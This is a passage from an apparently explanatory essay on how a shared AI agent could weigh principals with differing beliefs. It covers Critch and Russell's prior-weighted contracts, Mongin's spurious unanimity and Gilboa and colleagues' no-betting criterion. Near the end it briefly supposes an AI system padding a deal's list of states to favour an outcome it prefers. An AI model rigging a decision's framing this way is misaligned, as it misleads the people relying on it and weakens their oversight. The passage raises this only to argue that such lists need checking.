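After it rains, Bob has no cake and would rather have half. When he agreed to the policy, it was the best available according to his beliefs, but that gives him no reason to want it now. Critch and Russell observe that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

The whole gain depends on holding the loser to the contract. If the loser could always insist on half, Alice and Bob would each get half in any weather, and the contract would be worth 20 to them, the same as splitting the cake. A penalty would hold Bob to the contract only if it exceeded the 20 he could gain by breaking it. The two might readily agree to such a penalty, since each is 90% sure that the other will be tempted to break the contract. They could instead limit how far the weights can move. A limit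 just below 2 to 1 would remove the temptation, but also the gain, because the robot would always split the cake.

A person who can switch off an AI system is in a similar position to a principal who can break the contract. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where principals keep some control over the agent after building it. They wanted to make shared systems attractive to countries that might otherwise race to build their own, but a country that lost its bets would probably still be able to build its own system.

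The theorem also assumes that the principals' priors are common knowledge, and that neither wants to revise their beliefs after hearing the other's. If the agent had to rely on what they told it, they could gain by lying. Suppose Bob truthfully puts the probability of rain at 0.1 and Alice falsely puts it at 0.5. If it rains, her weight is five times his and she gets the cake. If it is dry, his weight is only 1.8 times hers, so they split it. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27.

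### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even if both parties are honest and keep their word, the agreement over the cake may not deserve much respect. Each likes the deal only because they think the other's forecast is wrong. Mongin calls it *spurious unanimity* when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and visitors that the old way of life will end, which they would welcome. The rest expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact, which is what they want. Everyone favours the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to fund it. The organisation has only the people's reasons to go on, and these conflict.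 The conflicting reasons don't justify refusing either, so the organisation has to judge for itself what the bridge will do.

People can also agree on a procedure for such reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds majority rule because each group believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. A person and an AI system might likewise agree on how to settle their disputes because each expects to win.

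Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) develop a test for this worry in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They compare two trades. In one, Alice swaps a banana for Bob's apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann gives this a probability of 2/3 and Bill gives it 1/3, so each expects to end up with $1.33. The two trades are mathematically the same, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about the probability, and no such error is possible when people only differ in taste.

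Under their *no-betting* criterion, a deal counts as an improvement if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the deal affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it.

The bet on oil fails, because Ann gains only if the probability is above 1/2 and Bill only if it is below. The cake contract also fails, because Alice prefers it to splitting the cake only if the probability of rain is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. No pure bet can pass, for the same reason that people with a common prior cannot all expect to gain from one.

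Deals between people with different beliefs can still pass. In another of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She gives success a probability of 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, gives it 0.3 and puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Barry gains on average at any probability above 1/6 and Agnes at any probability above 0, so both would gain on average at Agnes's 0.9. The decision to dig, where the two parties' probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, also passes because any probability above 0.5 supports digging for both.

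The second condition depends only on what each party stands to gain or lose in each state, so nobody has to know the parties' priors to apply it. This makes it easier to use than Critch and Russell's weights when a person and an AI system can't reliably tell each other what they believe.

The test is less strict than Mongin's argument. Suppose the people who want change value a flood of visitors at 10 and a little convenience at 1, while the traditionalists value them at −10 and 1. If everyone gave the flood a probability of 5%, both groups would want the bridge, so the bridge passes the test. Mongin would still call the agreement spurious, because the groups' actual reasons conflict.

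### Should anyone overrule a bet that both sides want?

One reply to both arguments is that people should be as free to act on their beliefs as on their tastes. If Alice and Bob understand the contract and stake only their own cake, a robot that refuses to carry it out leaves both worse off, judged by their own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues don't share this view, but they can imagine someone defending private bets this way. They cannot imagine the same defence for an institution that manages other people's money, such as a pension fund that accepts half the market's return because it has adopted unusually optimistic beliefs. An AI system that acts for many people is more like the pension fund than like Alice or Bob.

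Gilboa and colleagues argue that probabilities are less personal than tastes, because people ask experts about probabilities and criticise each other's estimates as unreasonable, which they do much less with tastes. Someone who thinks probabilities are just as personal will see no difference between the bet on oil and the swap of fruit. But even if rationality permits both 2/3 and 1/3, Ann and Bill can't both make money from the same bet.

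The criterion can be too strict or too lenient in other cases. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson later argued that it may be too narrow for people who are too unsure to settle on exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that such people can agree spuriously even when they share a set of possible beliefs. It proposes respecting unanimity only when they also have the same tastes.

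The result also depends on which states are listed. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart each have 2 and can invest it in a joint project. The project pays 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. She is certain of state 1 and he is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. This is a bet, and it fails the test. But the deal passes if the list includes a third state in which the project pays 4 to each, even though both consider that state impossible. Each would then expect 7/3 if all three states were equally likely. Other economists avoid this by allowing only probabilities that lie between the parties' own. Gilboa and colleagues reply that at least one of the two must be wrong, so both may also be wrong about state 3. But they concede that their test requires care in choosing the states. If an AI system drew up the list for a deal it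 favoured, someone else would have to check that every state on it was a real possibility.
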